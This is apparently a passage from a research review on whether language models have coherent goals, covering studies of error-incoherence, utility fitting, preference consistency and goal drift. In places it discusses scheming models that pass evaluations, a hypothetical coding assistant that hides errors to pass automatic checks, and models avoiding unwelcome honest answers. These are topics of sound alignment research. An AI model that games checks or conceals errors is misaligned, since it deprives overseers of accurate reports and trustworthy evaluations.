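RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence", which the original version of the paper used without a qualifier. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent's thoughts or actions don't fit together. Under the paper's technical definition, an almost perfect model is highly incoherent if its rare errors are random, and a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied, and that they had overstated some of the implications for alignment. The current version uses the term "error-incoherence".

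RobertM also thinks that the paper emphasised the wrong results about size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error incoherence fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The experiment with the imitated optimizer is weak evidence too. The smaller networks' bias came from a lack of skill, and a network that can't calculate the next step can stop short of the lowest point without having adopted a different goal.

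Even the result about reasoning length has another possible explanation. On some questions, perhaps only one answer has a short argument in its favour, and the others become plausible only after a long one. Any model would then give consistent answers in short attempts and varied answers in long ones. In that case the pattern would reflect how the questions are built rather than show that models lose track of their goals as they reason.

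A commenter defended the paper's relevance by arguing that a very capable model with the wrong objective should usually fail in the same way, because it would competently pursue that objective each time. One game-playing agent, for example, always ran right instead of going to the coin. Random failures would therefore be some evidence against such a model. RobertM replied that a schemer's failures could easily be random too, because its only errors under evaluation would be genuine mistakes.

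### Habits that conflict but never vary

The formula for error incoherence adds up the variance of each question separately, so it does not compare a model's behaviour on one question with its behaviour on another. An example is the robot that opens a door whenever it is in a blue corridor and shuts it whenever it is in a white one. If its owner wants the door open all day, the robot makes no errors in the blue corridor and the same error every time in the white one, which is pure bias. Its error incoherence is therefore 0, the score of a perfectly consistent agent, even though it repeatedly reverses its own actions.

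Suppose another robot has the single goal of keeping the door open, but its arm slips in 5% of attempts and knocks the door shut. Its error incoherence, calculated as in the table, is 0.95. By this measure, the robot with one goal is far more incoherent than the robot with two conflicting habits.

A standard result in statistics separates the two kinds of inconsistency. If each attempt counts as 1 when the robot opens the door and 0 when it shuts it, then

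total variance = average variance within contexts + variance between the contexts' averages

For the robot with conflicting habits, in two equally common corridors, the variance within contexts is 0 and the variance between them is 0.25. For a robot that tosses a coin everywhere, these values are swapped. Hägele and colleagues measured variation within a context. They varied the worked examples before each GPQA or MMLU question, but not the kind of task or setting. Their results are evidence about how reliable models are, but a bundle of stable habits could get any score from 0 upwards, depending on how consistently each habit operates.

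### Fitting one utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistency across different choices. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The pairs were drawn from a set of 500 outcomes, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

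They then looked for a single utility function that would predict the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

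Such a function predicted choices it had not been fitted to, and did so more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles like the one in the money pump. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. Simple probes trained on a network's internal activity could also predict an outcome's utility, and these worked better in larger models.

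This is fairly strong evidence that larger models answer such questionnaires more consistently. The objection that some utility function fits any behaviour is weaker here, because the function had to predict new choices. But a consistent ranking can come from many separate attractions, as seems to have happened in Brown and Young's maze agents. The choices also all came from one kind of situation, a questionnaire with two options.

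Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o implicitly valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life, but this preference depended on the response format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, roughly as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "no preference" every time.

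Khan and colleagues also gave five models opinion survey questions and changed details that should not affect the answer, such as whether "very important" was the first or last option. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to explain its reasoning before it rated two cover letters changed which one it preferred.

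Forcing a model to choose hides any gaps in its preferences, so adding a neutral option is an improvement. But the neutral answers may not reveal what GPT-4o values. The model may have a habit of declaring human lives equal whenever a prompt allows it, and other tendencies that determine its answer when the prompt forces a choice. Each format would then give repeatable results, but neither would be a good guide to how the model would allocate medical supplies.

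### Tests of newer models

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences respond sensibly when an outcome gets better. They took statements from Mazeika's set and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, versions of a statement about freedom of movement might range from a right to leave one's street to a right to travel anywhere. They discarded sets of versions whose order was unclear, which left 100. They then had models choose between every version and each of 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, its chance of choosing a version should never fall as the versions get better.

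When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. When they compared versions with outside statements, only about 60% of the seven-step curves never fell. There was no clear improvement with size. Without reasoning, 25% of curves never fell for the smallest version of GPT-5.4, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. Reasoning mattered more than size, raising these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%.

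This standard is demanding because a curve fails if it dips even once, however slightly. If the six steps were independent, a 92% chance of getting each one right would put about 60% of curves in order, so the results are compatible with a strong tendency to prefer better versions. The test can also be too lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80% with reasoning, but its average curves were unusually flat, so part of its score may come from not responding to differences between versions.

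The differences between subjects are harder to dismiss, and they mean that a model can look like a consistent maximizer on one subject and not on another. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 got 93% of its curves in order for statements about life and species, but only 43% for statements about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this happens because models reproduce disagreements in their training text.

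*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that preference cycles were rare in every model tested. The models did worst on a different requirement, that adding an option to a menu should not change the preference between the options already on it. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee shouldn't switch to coffee because the café also sells juice. If a model breaks this rule, its preferences depend on the context in which the options appear, and a test for cycles among pairs can easily miss this.

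All these studies asked models what they would choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead had 20 models, ranging in ability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, start work on whatever they picked. The models mostly preferred explaining concepts to giving ethical judgments, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. When choosing between a short and a long version of a task, they were more likely to choose the short one if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative.

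More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. However, some weaker models strongly tended to pick the first option, or the second, because of its position. Leaving out the most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, leaving them out weakened it to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

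Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a preference that depends on an option's position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for describing how the models behave. But "pick the option on the left" is a very simple heuristic, and losing it does not give a model a unified goal. Their other findings, such as the separate effects of tedium, obscenity and unwelcome truths, are about what one would expect from many attractions and aversions added together.

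### Whether a stated ranking guides other behaviour

A model that wanted some outcome would presumably work harder to bring it about. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' rankings and their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. These answers are still stated preferences, so they don't show whether a model would work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly.

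Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences also affect the quality of their work. They first worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or enacting various policies. A single utility function predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts, as entries in a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing this promise.

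Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since their entries won 77% of the time when they were told how important it was to perform well. The cause also had some effect, as entries written for plainly harmful causes won only about 40% of the time against entries with no sponsor. The models may have doubted that the sponsor was real, but a policy made of contextual heuristics would easily explain all of these results. Being asked to choose between outcomes would activate one set of tendencies, being urged to try hard would activate another, and a harmful cause would activate a reluctance to help.

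*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) found a similar gap between the values that ten models endorsed in a questionnaire and those they expressed when making decisions in realistic dilemmas. The human participants had a gap too, so such a gap doesn't distinguish language models from people, who presumably have some aims.

### Keeping to a goal during a task

Studies of goal drift examine whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal in its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated portfolio of shares to manage, with the goal of either making a profit or reducing emissions. News and messages pushed each agent towards the other goal. All the agents drifted to some extent, partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in a long transcript.

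Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in the right shares has a drift of 0.2, and an agent with none of it there has a drift of 1. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while drift stayed close to 0 for all the newer models.

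The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The instructions were the same, but the transcript contained 30 steps of another agent's bad investments. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally carried on in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

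In some runs, models invested new money according to the right goal but left the old money where it was. An investor who cared only about profit would move both. The models seem to have responded reliably to new budget but not to existing shares that no longer fit the goal. Unclear instructions were part of the problem, since GPT-5-mini made similar mistakes until the prompt stated explicitly that the whole budget counted.

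These results support the expectation that better models will be steadier during long tasks, at least under ordinary pressure. They are not evidence about whether the models have one goal of their own, because the goal came from the instructions. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions halfway through, the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, probably because their own earlier actions were still in the transcript.

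### What a test across contexts would need

The studies disagree about the effect of capability partly because they compare different things. The last column of the table gives the likely result for a policy with stable habits that conflict between contexts, such as the coding assistant that hides problems in software projects but points them out in chat.

| Study | What it compares | Change with capability | Result for stable, conflicting habits |
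|---|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated attempts at one question | Mixed | Errors look fully coherent |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between described outcomes | More coherent | Coherent if the questionnaire always activates the same habits |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Better and worse versions of an outcome | No clear trend | Incoherent only if the wording activates different habits |
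| Wang and colleagues | Choices between tasks | Fewer cycles between questions, unclear for professional tasks | Coherent if the habits produce a fixed ranking of tasks |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Stated ranking and quality of work | Not tested | Could reveal a conflict between the two settings |
| Menon and colleagues | Steps in pursuit of an assigned goal | Newer models steadier | Coherent if the task keeps the same habits active |

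A direct test of coherence would change the setting while keeping the stakes the same. Different behaviour in different settings isn't enough to show that a model lacks a unified goal, because a single goal can require different actions. For example, someone who wants to stay dry carries an umbrella only when it might rain.

Researchers could instead measure how a model trades one thing against another. Suppose the coding assistant can pass some extra automatic checks only by hiding an error of known severity. The researchers would find the number of extra checks at which it hides the error half of the time in a software project, then do the same in a chat and in a spreadsheet. If the assistant has one utility function with fixed weights on honesty and passing checks, this number should be about the same everywhere. If it is 2 in the software project and 40 in the chat, no single pair of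 weights fits both. Repeating each choice many times would show whether the difference was larger than the model's ordinary randomness.

The assistant might also believe that passing checks matters more in a software project, so fixed aims could lead to different choices. The researchers would need to state the consequences clearly and check that the model's beliefs about them were the same in every setting. They could also make the checks worthless and see whether the assistant stopped hiding errors, as in the devaluation experiments with rats. The strongest evidence for unified aims would be that weights estimated in some settings predicted the assistant's choices in settings left out of the estimate. The choices that Mazeika and colleagues held back came from the same questionnaire as the rest, so predicting them was a much easier test.

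Researchers would ideally test whether capability makes the weights more uniform by comparing snapshots from one training run, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking. Models from different developers differ in much more than capability, and Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Every snapshot would also need to be able to do the tasks, because a weak model that reports an error in one setting and seems to hide it in another may not have noticed it in the second.
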